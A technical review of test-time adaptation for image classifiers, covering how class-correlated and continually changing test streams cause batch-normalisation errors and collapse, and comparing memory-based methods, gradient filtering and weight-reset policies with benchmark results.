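The order of the test images does not affect how many errors a model makes if it uses fixed weights and saved normalisation statistics. It may affect an adapted model, whose batch statistics depend on which inputs arrive together and whose persistent weights depend on which inputs came earlier. The same method can therefore do very well or very badly on one corruption benchmark, depending on how researchers arrange the images.

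### Five kinds of stream

Two things can vary as a stream goes on: how common each class is, and what each class looks like. If $p_t(y)$ and $p_t(x|y)$ describe these at time $t$, an input at that time comes from

$$p_t(x)=\sum_y p_t(y)\,p_t(x|y)$$

In the table, a domain is one version of $p(x|y)$, such as foggy images.

| Stream | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled from one distribution | Nothing | One corruption of ImageNet-C in random order |
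| Temporally correlated in class | $p_t(y)$ | Frames from a motorway, mostly of cars |
| Mixed domains within a batch | The domain of each input, independently | Photos that users upload from many cameras |
| Changing | $p_t(x\mid y)$, gradually or abruptly | Nightfall, or a car leaving a tunnel |
| Returning | $p_t(x\mid y)$, which goes back to an earlier version | Day and night on a fixed camera |

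A mixed stream is stationary, since every input is drawn independently from the same mixture of domains. It is difficult only because inputs from different domains need different means, and a batch has a single mean.

A real stream can be of several kinds at once. *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (Yuan, Xie and Li, 2023) combines changing domains with correlated classes and calls the result "practical test-time adaptation". In one example, a surveillance camera films more people after working hours, and the light changes from day to night. *Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) later widened the term to cover any pattern of class frequencies.

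Many papers call a stream "non-i.i.d." if its inputs are not independent draws from one distribution, but the term can mean two things. In *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022), it means that neighbouring inputs tend to share a class. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) also uses it for ImageNet-C images grouped by corruption, which most other papers would call a continual stream.

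Researchers usually create class correlation artificially. *GoTTA be Diverse*, for example, draws each batch's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\delta$ controls how uneven they are. With $C$ classes, two random images from one batch share a class with probability $(1+\delta)/(1+C\delta)$. At the usual $\delta=0.1$, this is 55% for ten classes but 10% for 100 classes. The same $\delta$ therefore produces much less varied batches on CIFAR-10-C than on CIFAR-100-C.

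### The continual setting

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) introduced the continual setting, in which a model adapts online, without source data, to an input distribution that keeps changing with no signal to mark the changes. At step $t$ the model must predict the labels of the current inputs $x_t$, and it may then update its weights from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$ for future inputs. It is scored on the error of these online predictions.

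The standard test runs a CIFAR-10 model through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, one after another, at the highest severity. Three kinds of noise come first, then four kinds of blur, followed by snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Li and colleagues point out that "continually changing" here means a series of periods, each with a fixed distribution. The distribution changes only 14 times in 150,000 images, each time abruptly.

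Wang and Fink's group also measured how much a boundary signal helps. Tent had an error of 18.6% when the researchers reset it at each new corruption and 20.7% when it continued without a signal. Test-time normalisation, which learns nothing from one batch to the next, had an error of 20.4%.

The average hides an effect of the order. Tent had lower error without resets on the second and third corruptions (20.6% against 23.5%, and 28.6% against 33.0%). The first three corruptions are all noise, so what it learned on one probably helped on the next. On all but one of the remaining corruptions, it did worse without resets. A continual score therefore depends partly on whether consecutive corruptions are similar. For ImageNet-C, the group averaged over ten different orders.

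In the gradual version, each corruption rises from severity 1 to 5 and falls back to 1 before the next one begins. The unadapted model had an error of 24.8%, test-time normalisation 13.7% and Tent 30.7%. Each corruption now has nine stages, so the stream is nine times as long if every stage contains 10,000 images, and mistakes have far more time to accumulate. Tent's result therefore does not show that it copes worse with gradual change than with abrupt change.

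To test how methods handle recurring conditions, the group gave a street-scene segmentation model 400 images each of fog, night, rain and snow, in a cycle repeated ten times. Tent's mIoU on fog fell from 69.0 in the first round to 61.8 in the tenth. Since every round uses the same images, the loss must come from changes in the model. A good score in a later round is harder to interpret, because the method may have benefited from seeing those images before, whereas a real second winter would bring new ones.

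The continual setting differs from supervised continual learning, where a developer trains a model on a sequence of labelled datasets and then tests it on all of them. A model that forgets the first dataset does badly on that test. Continual adaptation has no labels, and forgetting how to handle fog reduces accuracy only if fog returns. The term "catastrophic forgetting" can also mislead, because Yuan and colleagues use it for a loss of accuracy on new inputs after a run of correlated ones, which can happen without a return to an earlier domain.

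### Why the order of classes matters

Suppose one feature separates two equally common classes. Its values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, centred at +1 for the first class and −1 for the second. A classifier with its threshold at 0 misclassifies 2.3% of inputs.

Test-time normalisation subtracts the batch mean before the classifier applies its threshold. In a balanced batch the mean is about 0, so this has little effect. But if a batch contains only the first class, its mean is about +1. Subtracting it centres the class on 0, and half of the inputs fall on the wrong side of the threshold. Dividing by the standard deviation does not help, because it does not change any signs. Using the saved mean of 0 would have given almost no errors on this batch.

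If the first class makes up a share $\pi$ of the batch, the mean is $2\pi-1$ and the error becomes

$$\pi\,\Phi\big(-4(1-\pi)\big)+(1-\pi)\,\Phi(-4\pi)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Share of the first class | Error after subtracting the batch mean |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3% |
| 70% | 8.1% |
| 80% | 17.0% |
| 90% | 31.0% |
| 100% | 50.0% |

A batch that mixes two domains causes a related problem even if its classes are balanced. For example, if half of the inputs come from the original domain and half from a domain that adds 2 to every value, the classes are centred at +1 and −1 in the first domain and at +3 and +1 in the second. Subtracting the batch mean of 1 moves them to 0 and −2 in the first domain and to +2 and 0 in the second. The threshold then splits one class in each domain in half, so the error is 25%.

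With the saved mean, the error would have been 2.3% in the original domain and 48.9% in the shifted one, or 25.6% overall. Test-time normalisation has therefore gained almost nothing, and half of the errors now fall on inputs that the model used to classify correctly. Giving each domain its own mean would bring the error back to 2.3%, but this requires knowing which inputs come from the same domain.

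Correlated classes also damage the learned weights. Boudiaf and colleagues illustrate this with two clusters, red and green. Entropy minimisation moves the decision boundary away from the inputs in the current batch. After two batches of red inputs, the boundary has moved past the green cluster, so the model labels the next green inputs red. In an experiment with batches sorted by class, they found that accuracy collapsed at two of three learning rates. Prediction entropy showed no distinctive sign of the problem, so an operator without labels could not have detected the collapse from entropy.

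In 2022, Gong and colleagues compared shuffled and class-correlated versions of CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. The table gives error rates, including those of LAME and NOTE, two methods designed for correlated streams.

| Method | Shuffled | Correlated in class |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Test-time normalisation | 21.6% | 73.4% |
| Tent | 18.8% | 76.4% |
| CoTTA | 17.8% | 75.5% |
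| LAME | 44.1% | 36.2% |
| NOTE | 20.1% | 21.1% |

CoTTA, the best method on the shuffled stream, was among the worst on the correlated one. Almost all of the increase in Tent's error also occurred with test-time normalisation alone, so leaving out the gradient steps would barely have helped. On CIFAR-100-C, correlation raised the error of test-time normalisation by only 18.4 points, from 46.6% to 65.0%, compared with 51.8 points on CIFAR-10-C. Larger batches also reduced the damage because they contain more classes, but they make users wait longer for predictions.

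### Correcting the outputs and leaving the weights alone

LAME, the method that Boudiaf and colleagues propose, freezes the whole model and adjusts only its predictions within each batch. It assumes that inputs with similar features probably share a class. Let $q_i$ be the model's class probabilities for input $i$, $z_i$ the corrected probabilities and $w_{ij}$ the similarity between the features of inputs $i$ and $j$. LAME minimises

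$$\sum_i D_{KL}(z_i\,\|\,q_i)-\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,z_i^{\top}z_j$$

The first term keeps each prediction close to the model's own, and the second rewards similar inputs for having the same prediction. LAME repeats the following update until the predictions settle:

$$z_{ik}\ \propto\ q_{ik}\exp\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}z_{jk}\Big)$$

For example, suppose a doubtful image has probabilities (0.45, 0.55) and two close neighbours with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) each, and both similarities are 1. After one update, the first class has weight $0.45e^{1.8}\approx2.72$ and the second has $0.55e^{0.2}\approx0.67$. The probability of the first class rises from 45% to 80%, so the image's label changes.

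Agreement between nearest neighbours helps when a batch contains many images of the same class. In a shuffled batch of 64 images from 1,000 equally common classes, there is only a 6% chance that a given image shares its class with any other. Its nearest neighbour therefore probably belongs to a different class, and agreement between the two would be a mistake.

The 2022 results fit this explanation. On two video datasets and a version of ImageNetV2 sorted by class, LAME raised accuracy by an average of 6.7 points. The largest gain, 15 points, was on ImageNetV2, where the artificial ordering best suits LAME's assumption. On shuffled streams without changes in class frequency, LAME didn't help, and at worst it lowered accuracy by about half a point.

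LAME's other advantage is that it has few settings to tune. Boudiaf's group used 12 validation streams to choose one set of hyperparameters for each method, then kept it for all tests. Averaged over seven test streams, a ResNet-50 was 52.1% accurate without adaptation, 49.7% with Tent and 55.7% with LAME. On a second ResNet-50, trained slightly differently, accuracy was 53.4% without adaptation, 28.5% with Tent and 57.7% with LAME. LAME needed about half as much time and memory as Tent. Since it keeps nothing between batches, a change of domain cannot leave it with bad weights, but it also cannot accumulate information about a new domain.

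### Rebuilding a balanced stream from memory

NOTE and RoTTA store some of their inputs in a memory and adapt on these stored samples instead of the latest batch. If the memory contains a balanced mixture of classes, the data used for adaptation resembles a shuffled stream.

NOTE keeps 64 inputs, sorted by predicted class. When the memory is full, it handles a new input as follows.

1. If the predicted class is not the largest one in memory, the input replaces a random member of the largest class.
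2. Otherwise it replaces a random member of its own class, with probability $m/n$. Here $m$ is the number of that class in memory and $n$ the number encountered so far.

After every 64 inputs, NOTE updates its normalisation statistics from the memory and takes one entropy-minimisation step on the scales and shifts. It predicts each input's label without using the other inputs in a batch.

NOTE also replaces the batch-normalisation layers. Its layer uses the saved mean unless the current image's mean differs from it by more than a margin of $4\sigma/\sqrt{L}$, where $\sigma$ is the saved standard deviation and $L$ the number of positions. Small differences may come from what the image shows, but large ones are more likely to come from a shift. With $\sigma=1$ and 64 positions, the margin is 0.5. If the image's mean differs by 0.3, the layer uses the saved mean unchanged. If it differs by 1.2,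 the layer moves the saved mean towards the image's mean by 0.7, the amount beyond the margin.

This layer has to be in the network during source training, so NOTE is not a fully test-time method. The layer also accounts for most of the improvement. On the correlated CIFAR-10-C stream, it alone reduced error from 42.3% to 24.6%, and adding the memory reduced it to 21.1%. With the memory and ordinary batch normalisation, error was 27.5%, which is a better guide to the error an operator who cannot retrain the model can expect.

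Gong's group also tested NOTE on data recorded in time order. KITTI-Rain is driving footage with artificial rain, while HARTH and ExtraSensory contain human activity data from body-worn sensors and smartphones. The table gives error rates.

| Method | KITTI-Rain | HARTH | ExtraSensory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 12.3% | 62.6% | 50.2% |
| Test-time normalisation | 35.4% | 68.6% | 56.0% |
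| Tent | 39.6% | 64.1% | 56.0% |
| LAME | 11.3% | 61.0% | 50.7% |
| NOTE | 10.9% | 51.0% | 45.4% |

Tent more than tripled the error on the driving footage, so the problem is not limited to artificial streams. NOTE's 1.4-point gain on that footage is smaller than the 3.6-point standard deviation across its three runs, but its gain on HARTH is much larger.

NOTE's memory and running averages work best when the domain stays fixed. Each update moves its normalisation statistics only 1% of the way towards the memory's statistics. The old statistics therefore still have half the weight 69 updates, or about 4,400 images, after an abrupt change. Each corruption in the continual sequence lasts 10,000 images, and the old statistics would still have about a fifth of the weight when it ends.

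Yuan and colleagues designed RoTTA for domains that change as well. Its memory reserves an equal number of places for each predicted class and gives every stored input a score

$$\mathcal H=\frac{1}{1+e^{-A/N}}+\frac{U}{\log C}$$

where $A$ is the input's age, $N$ the size of the memory, $U$ the entropy of the prediction and $C$ the number of classes. Inputs with high scores are the first to go, so the memory favours recent and confident examples. RoTTA normalises with running averages taken from this memory. It trains against a slowly changing copy of the model and gives old examples less influence.

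The score can work poorly when the domain changes abruptly. Its age term starts at 0.5 and never exceeds 1, while its uncertainty term runs from 0 to 1. A new input whose prediction has more than half the maximum entropy therefore scores worse than any input predicted with full confidence, however old. Just after a change, when predictions on new images are uncertain, the memory may keep confidently predicted images from the old domain and reject the new ones needed for adaptation.

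In 2023, Yuan's group tested RoTTA on streams that changed in both domain and class. They reported that it reduced error by at least 5.9 points on CIFAR-10-C, 5.5 on CIFAR-100-C and 2.2 on DomainNet, compared with the best earlier method on each.

A balanced memory prepares the model for balanced classes, but the next inputs may nearly all belong to one class, such as cars. Li and colleagues therefore keep the balanced training and then adjust the outputs towards the classes that are currently common. ROID, a method in the 2023 survey by Wang and colleagues, makes a similar correction using class frequencies estimated from the average prediction $\hat p$ in the batch. It smooths the estimate to $(\hat p+\gamma)/(1+\gamma C)$, where a larger $\gamma$ brings it closer to equal frequencies. Both methods infer which classes are common from the model's own predictions, so they can reinforce an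 error if the model already overpredicts a class.

### Which inputs the memory should keep

The GoTTA study from 2026 separates the choice of memory from the choice of adaptation method. It combines ten methods with several memories on a continual, class-correlated stream of CIFAR-10-C images. It also introduces memories that avoid storing near-duplicates. The best of these, FPS, rejects a new input if it is too similar to a stored input of the same predicted class. If that class has no free place, RoTTA's score determines whether the new input replaces its nearest neighbour.

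The table gives accuracy with a memory of 32 inputs. The unadapted model had an accuracy of 56.5%.

| Memory | Test-time normalisation | RoTTA | NOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 50.1% | – |
| Latest 32 inputs | 72.6% | 68.9% | 71.0% |
| Random sample of all inputs so far | 50.5% | 40.3% | 54.2% |
| NOTE's memory | 72.5% | 69.7% | 70.3% |
| RoTTA's memory | 71.5% | 69.2% | 72.8% |
| FPS | 76.1% | 73.9% | 69.3% |

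In the table, diversity within each class added a few points for two methods and did not help NOTE. This supports a weaker claim than that of *GoTTA be Diverse*, which concludes that such diversity is a key factor. A plain queue of the latest 32 inputs does nothing to improve balance or diversity, yet it gives test-time normalisation 47.9 of the 51.4 points that FPS adds. Most of the benefit must come from something else, perhaps from no longer normalising each batch with its own statistics.

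Recency appears to matter more. A random sample of all earlier inputs did badly because, late in the sequence, most of it comes from corruptions that have ended. In Gong's 2022 experiments, a similar random memory worked about as well as NOTE's balanced one, with errors of 20.5% and 21.1%. Yuan's group considers the domain in those experiments fixed, in which case old inputs were as useful as new ones.

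The advantage of FPS also depends on memory size. With 64 places, NOTE's memory and FPS performed about equally for test-time normalisation, at 76.6% and 76.5% respectively. With eight places, FPS reached only 52.4%, less than the unadapted model, while NOTE's memory reached 62.9%. These figures come from a single random seed, so small differences are unreliable.

FPS measures similarity between the stored class probabilities, although the paper often calls this diversity of features. Two very different photographs of dogs therefore count as duplicates if the model gives both the same confident prediction. On ImageNet-C, the memory had 64 places for 1,000 classes, so few classes could have a second member to compare. CDS, another of the new memories, had the same accuracy there as RoTTA's own memory when combined with RoTTA (38.65%).

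The other seven methods, including Tent, SHOT, EATA and CoTTA, stayed below 25% whichever 32-input memory they used. A better memory therefore does not solve the problem of correlated streams for every method.

### Filtering gradients and seeking flat minima

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recommends networks with group or layer normalisation, because mixed domains, uneven classes and small batches all distort the batch mean and variance. Group and layer normalisation compute the mean and variance within each input, so they avoid the errors in both worked examples above.

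Entropy minimisation can still fail after the layers are changed. On a group-normalised ResNet-50 under severe Gaussian noise, Tent ended up predicting the same class for every image, even though the images were shuffled. The gradients grew sharply as this collapse began, then shrank almost to zero.

SAR, the group's method, tries to limit the effect of such gradients.

1. Discard inputs whose prediction entropy exceeds a threshold. Many of them produce large, unreliable gradients.
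2. For the remaining inputs, move the adjustable weights a short distance in the direction that raises entropy fastest.
3. Compute the gradient at this worse point, return to the original weights and apply the gradient there.

The last two steps approximately minimise

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}E(x;\theta+\epsilon)$$

where $E$ is the prediction entropy and $\rho$ the length of the trial step. This favours a flat region, where a small change to the weights hardly alters the entropy, so a bad gradient that passes the filter does less damage. Niu's group filters by entropy because its range is always 0 to $\ln C$, while the size of gradients varies between models and shifts. SAR also restores the source weights if average entropy becomes suspiciously low.

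The SAR paper tests the method on mixtures of 15 corruptions, on streams with uneven classes and on single inputs. SAR's filter keeps confident predictions on the assumption that most are correct. It does not check class balance, so a batch of 64 images all confidently classified as dogs passes in full. SAR relies on the network's normalisation layers and the flat minimum to keep such a batch from harming the model.

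On the correlated stream in the GoTTA study, SAR reached only 24.9% accuracy without a memory. The network used batch normalisation, which SAR's designers advise against, so the result does not test SAR as they intended it, but it is relevant to operators whose models have such layers. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR with a bank of prototype features and two further penalties, meant to stop the features from collapsing along with the predictions.

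### Using the order of video frames

NOTE and RoTTA are designed to undo the order of the stream. *Remembering by Reconstructing* (Swinnen and Tuytelaars, 2026) instead uses the order as information. For example, if the last few frames came from a corridor, the next one probably will too.

The model has a second output branch that learns to reconstruct hidden patches of an image. A developer first trains a base model with weights $\theta_0$, then trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights $\Delta_k$, for each domain. This stage is ordinary supervised continual learning. Each adapter makes the model better in its own domain and worse in others, both at the main task and at reconstruction.

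During use, the model combines the adapters as

$$\theta=\theta_0+\sum_k c_k\Delta_k$$

Every 16 frames, the method hides parts of some recent frames and takes one gradient step on the reconstruction loss, changing only the coefficients $c_k$. The adapter that suits the current place reconstructs the frames best, so its coefficient should grow. Before the main task uses the coefficients, a low-temperature softmax sharpens the differences between them. The procedure uses no later frames, so its predictions satisfy the causal condition.

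The reconstruction loss does not involve class predictions, so a long run of one class cannot reinforce the model's predictions of that class the way it does under entropy minimisation. When the camera returns to an earlier place, the model needs to recover only a few coefficients, because the adapters never change. In a place unlike any in training, however, it can only blend the adapters it has.

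Swinnen and Tuytelaars built on earlier video research, which found that adapting a model to nearby frames made it worse on distant ones, and that this forgetting was necessary for the best results on the current frames. If so, a benchmark that penalises all forgetting would favour the wrong method for a camera that only has to label the current frame.

To test gradual changes, the two researchers used camera glasses to record a continuous walk through five environments, including stretches between them that the model had not seen in training. A second test joins 60 short action clips from one domain before switching to another. Shuffling the frames of either stream would remove the information the method relies on, so its results cannot carry over to streams whose domain changes from one input to the next.

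## Resetting the weights or keeping them

When the data stream changes, weights adapted to earlier images may improve or worsen predictions on the next one. Restoring the source weights removes accumulated errors, but also anything useful the model learned during adaptation. Researchers have tried six policies, which differ in the information they require.

| Policy | What the system needs to know | Examples |
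|---|---|---|
| Reset after every input or batch | Nothing | MEMO, standard test-time training |
| Reset at each domain boundary | When the distribution changes | Many benchmark results |
| Reset at fixed intervals | A suitable interval | RDumb |
| Reset when a detector fires | A sign of failure that needs no labels | SAR, ASR |
| Restore only some of the weights | Which ones, and how often | CoTTA, ASR |
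| Never reset | Nothing | Tent by default |

ASR (adaptive and selective reset) combines two of these policies. Some other methods never reset the weights but keep them near their source values. EATA penalizes moving away from those values, and ROID averages the current weights with the source weights.

### The signal in benchmark resets

Many benchmark results come from resetting the model's weights at each new corruption, which requires a signal that the corruption has changed. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the continual setting, point out that real applications usually lack this signal.

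In their test on CIFAR-10-C, the signal reduced Tent's error by only 2.1 points. The effect can be far larger with 100 classes, as *SloMo-Fast* (Iftee, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) found by running Tent with and without the signal. The table gives the error rates.

| Dataset | No adaptation | Tent, one corruption at a time | Tent, continuing through all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 43.5% | 18.2% | 20.0% |
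| CIFAR-100-C | 46.4% | 31.1% | 62.2% |

With the signal, Tent removes a third of the errors on CIFAR-100-C. Without it, Tent does worse than no adaptation.

### What a model gains by keeping its weights

Sun and colleagues (2020) tested test-time training with and without resets, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The online version, which keeps its updates, did better on corrupted images even though it took one gradient step per image and the version with resets took ten. Compared with a model that did not adapt, the online version lowered error on CIFAR-10-C by more than 24 points on the three kinds of noise and by 38 points on pixelation. On ImageNet-C, its accuracy had risen clearly after 10,000 images of a corruption and was still rising at the end of the 50,000.

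Those streams each contained a single corruption at a fixed severity. In another test, Sun's group gradually raised the noise from the lowest severity to the highest. Every method made more errors as the noise grew, but the error of online test-time training rose more slowly than that of the jointly trained model with fixed weights. Online test-time training also beat the standard version. Weights fitted to slightly weaker noise are a good starting point for the next image. However, the noise only increased, and each type had its own run, so the experiment does not test whether the model can recover when the noise is replaced by something else.

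Keeping the weights made almost no difference on video frames, where accuracy was 45.2% with resets and 45.4% without. The test frames came from separate clips, so there was probably little common shift to learn.

Results for MEMO depend heavily on which weights it can change. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran it both with a reset after every image and with no resets. The table gives accuracy, which was 67.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 46.5% on ImageNet-C without adaptation.

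| Weights MEMO may change | CIFAR-10-C, reset | CIFAR-10-C, kept | ImageNet-C, reset | ImageNet-C, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.7% | 69.7% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| First layer | 69.0% | 75.4% | 46.6% | 46.4% |
| Early blocks | 69.0% | 75.3% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Last layer | 67.9% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

Changing all the weights worked best with resets, but without them it ruined the ImageNet model, and changing only the early blocks gave the highest accuracy. Lee and colleagues explain that corruption alters local patterns of pixels, which the early layers process, while the later layers hold features that the model still needs. An engineer who chose which weights to change by testing with resets would therefore have picked the worst option for a model that runs without them.

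### Collapse as a feedback loop

Collapse can start with a few wrong pseudo-labels. Training on them makes the model more likely to give the same labels to similar inputs. Some of those inputs previously received the right label, so the next update uses more wrong labels than the last.

Tent's results on CIFAR-100-C in the 2022 experiments by Wang and colleagues fit this pattern. On the first corruption, Tent's error was 37.2%, compared with 73.0% for the unadapted model. By the eighth, Tent's error was 58.4% and the unadapted model's was 39.5%. On the last, they were 90.4% and 41.2%.

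In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) reproduced collapse in a model small enough to analyse. The model classifies points in a plane, using batch normalisation followed by one linear layer. The two classes differ along one direction. The corruption rotates the points slightly and adds noise, mostly at right angles to that direction.

A simplified calculation shows how entropy minimisation can come to rely on the noise. Let $s$ be the informative coordinate and $n$ the noisy one, uncorrelated and each with mean zero, and let the score be $z=as+bn$. The entropy gradient from the earlier sections is $dH/dz=-z\,p(1-p)$. For scores near zero, $p(1-p)$ is about 1/4, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the two weights by

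$$\Delta a\approx\frac{\eta}{4}\,E[s^2]\,a,\qquad \Delta b\approx\frac{\eta}{4}\,E[n^2]\,b$$

Each weight grows in proportion to the mean square of its input, whether or not that input helps to predict the class. If the noise varies more than the signal, the noise weight $b$ grows faster than the signal weight $a$. The noise then determines more of the answers, and each further step increases its influence.

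For example, suppose the classes are centred at $s=+1$ and $s=-1$ with variance 1, so that $E[s^2]=2$, and the noise has variance 25. A classifier that ignores the noise is 84% accurate. If a small rotation gives the noise a tenth of the signal's weight, accuracy falls to 81%. With $\eta=0.01$, the ratio $b/a$ grows by nearly 6% per step. After 50 steps it is about 1.6 and accuracy is 55%, not much better than guessing. The approximation overstates how fast the ratio grows once scores become large, because confident predictions have small gradients.

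In the full simulation, the model adapted and stayed accurate when the noise variance was 4. When the variance was 25, its accuracy first rose and then collapsed, so an operator who watched only the beginning would have concluded that adaptation was working.

The adapted weights also grew steadily in the simulation, and Press and colleagues found the same growth in a ResNet-50. But in the ResNet-50 the growth became noticeable only well after accuracy had collapsed, so weight size would be a poor warning of collapse.

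### CoTTA's partial restoration

CoTTA, which Wang and colleagues proposed for the continual setting, is designed to weaken this loop in several places. It keeps two copies of the model, a student and a teacher, which both start with the source weights. It processes each batch as follows.

1. The teacher predicts class probabilities. If the source model has low confidence in an input, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over 32 augmented copies of it.
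2. The student takes one gradient step towards the teacher's probabilities. This step may change every weight.
3. The teacher moves a little towards the student, by $\theta'\leftarrow\alpha\theta'+(1-\alpha)\theta$, where $\theta'$ are the teacher's weights, $\theta$ the student's, and $\alpha$ controls how slowly the teacher changes.
4. Each of the student's weights returns to its source value with probability 0.01.

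The teacher also supplies the system's answers. It changes slowly, so one bad update to the student has little immediate effect on the labels. Augmentation is meant to make the labels more accurate, and random restoration removes errors already in the weights.

On the CIFAR-10-C sequence, the slowly changing teacher alone lowered error from Tent's 20.7% to 18.3%. Adding augmentation lowered it to 17.4%, and adding restoration lowered it to 16.2%. Without restoration, errors still accumulated. On the twelfth corruption, contrast, CoTTA's error was 13.6% without restoration and 10.6% with it.

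At a restoration probability of 0.01, a weight goes an average of 100 steps between restorations, which amounts to a continuous partial reset. On the repeated cycle of street scenes, CoTTA's mIoU on fog fell only from 70.9 to 70.8, while Tent's fell by about seven points.

### RDumb and streams of 7.5 million images

Press and colleagues suspected that such tests were too short, and built a longer benchmark called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each image has two ImageNet-C corruptions. Over time, one weakens in steps of a quarter of a severity level while the other grows stronger, so fog may slowly turn into snow. They measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 on every combination and chose sequences of combinations that keep it roughly constant, so harder images alone cannot explain a fall in an adapted model's accuracy. The benchmark has three difficulty levels with nine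 runs each, and every run contains 7.5 million images made by randomly cropping and flipping the ImageNet validation photographs.

RDumb is a deliberately simple method that adapts with the filtered entropy loss of ETA, which is EATA without its penalty, and restores all the source weights every 1,000 steps. With 64 images per step, it resets every 64,000 images, or about 117 times in a run. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50.

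| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Test-time normalisation | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA, never reset | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Three rows come close to comparing reset policies for a single method, ETA. If it were reset after every batch, ETA would reduce to test-time normalisation, as Tent does in its default form. At the medium level, accuracy is 27.9% with that policy, 38.9% with a reset every 1,000 steps and 1.1% with no resets. Learning across batches therefore helps at that level, but only for a limited time.

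The exact reset interval matters less. On four corruptions outside the main 15, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000. ETA's accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then fell more slowly than it had risen, so a reset causes only a short period of poor predictions. An operator still has to choose the interval without labels, and one that suits this benchmark may not suit another stream.

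A method that improves accuracy on a short test sequence can reduce it on a longer one. In the 2022 experiments on ImageNet-C, Tent reduced error from 82.4% to 66.5% over a sequence of all 15 corruptions. In the 2023 experiments on such a sequence, Tent lowered accuracy from the unadapted model's 18.0% to 15.6%. The later study used 50,000 images per corruption, which Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, describe as ten times the usual number. The extra length is a likely cause of the difference, though the studies may also differ in other ways.

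CoTTA's collapse on CCC shows that restoring some weights does not guarantee stability. Press's group describes CoTTA as restoring 0.1% of the weights per step, a tenth of the rate in the original CoTTA paper, so the result may not apply at the original rate.

EATA came close to RDumb on the ResNet-50 but was less dependable on other networks. On the medium level with a vision transformer, it scored 38.5%, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, while RDumb scored 50.2%. This result may understate EATA's accuracy, because Press's group estimated the importance of its weights from the first 2,000 images of the corrupted stream, whereas the original code uses clean images.

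Another way to prevent collapse is to pull the weights back more strongly the further they drift from the source, as PeTTA does in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023). In tests by Lim and colleagues, PeTTA did not collapse at any level of CCC, but it gained little. It scored 36.9% on the easy level, three points above no adaptation.

### A test that found no collapse

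One experiment seems to contradict these results. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) ran Tent, EATA and test-time normalisation on 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C without resetting the weights. The stream went through six corruptions at the highest severity, 32 batches at a time, and then returned to the first two. None of the methods collapsed. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise was 74.37% the first time and 76.37% the second, after 160 batches of other corruptions.

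This stream is much shorter than CCC. The paper doesn't give its batch size, but the accuracies it reports for each block are all multiples of 1/2,048, which fits 32 batches of 64 images. On that assumption the whole stream has 16,384 images, and a CCC run is about 458 times as long. The 256 updates are about a quarter of RDumb's interval between resets. In Press's experiments, ETA had barely passed its best accuracy by that point, so a collapse would have been surprising.

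Tent classified only about 41 more of the 2,048 images correctly on the second visit. Test-time normalisation had exactly the same accuracy on both visits, which suggests that the images were the same, so Tent may have benefited from having already adapted to them.

EATA's stability in this test is weak evidence of how it behaves with its intended settings. Guha Majumdar and Saha set its limit on similarity to the average of earlier predictions at 0.05, which is EATA's original value for ImageNet, instead of 0.4, its original value for CIFAR-10. If all classes are equally common, a fully confident prediction has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{C}$ to the average, which is 0.03 with 1,000 classes but 0.32 with ten. A limit of 0.05 therefore rejects almost every confident prediction on CIFAR-10-C. This probably explains why EATA's accuracy was almost identical to that of test-time normalisation.

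The two studies differ in more than length. Press and colleagues also ran Tent on a repeating sequence of CIFAR-10-C corruptions at the highest severity, and it had not collapsed after 100 million images. That is much stronger evidence of stability than 256 batches. On CIFAR-100-C, however, Tent collapsed within a single sequence of 150,000 images. The dataset and the number of classes evidently matter too, so a long run on ten classes cannot establish that a method is safe on 1,000.

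### What a full reset throws away

The main objection to RDumb is that conditions often return. A model that has adapted to fog and is then reset has to adapt again when the fog comes back.

Lim and colleagues measured this drawback on four severe ImageNet-C corruptions, repeated in a cycle 20 times. They added different reset policies to ROID, which makes the comparison fairer than one between unrelated methods.

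| Reset policy added to ROID | Accuracy, first visit | Accuracy, 20th visit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.32% | 38.02% |
| Every 1,000 steps, all weights (RDumb) | 35.60% | 35.75% |
| When needed, some weights (ASR) | 35.66% | 42.96% |

With full resets, the model was hardly better on the 20th visit than on the first. Without resets it gained 2.7 points, and with ASR it gained 7.3, so the objection is correct for this stream. Retained weights were less valuable on another recurring stream, made from four visual styles in ImageNet-D109, where ASR gained only 0.2 points between the same two visits and RDumb lost 0.5.

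ASR chooses when to reset by measuring how strongly a batch's predictions concentrate on a few classes. It averages the model's raw class scores over the batch, converts them into probabilities $\hat p_c$ and computes

$$\mathcal C=\sum_c \hat p_c\log\hat p_c$$

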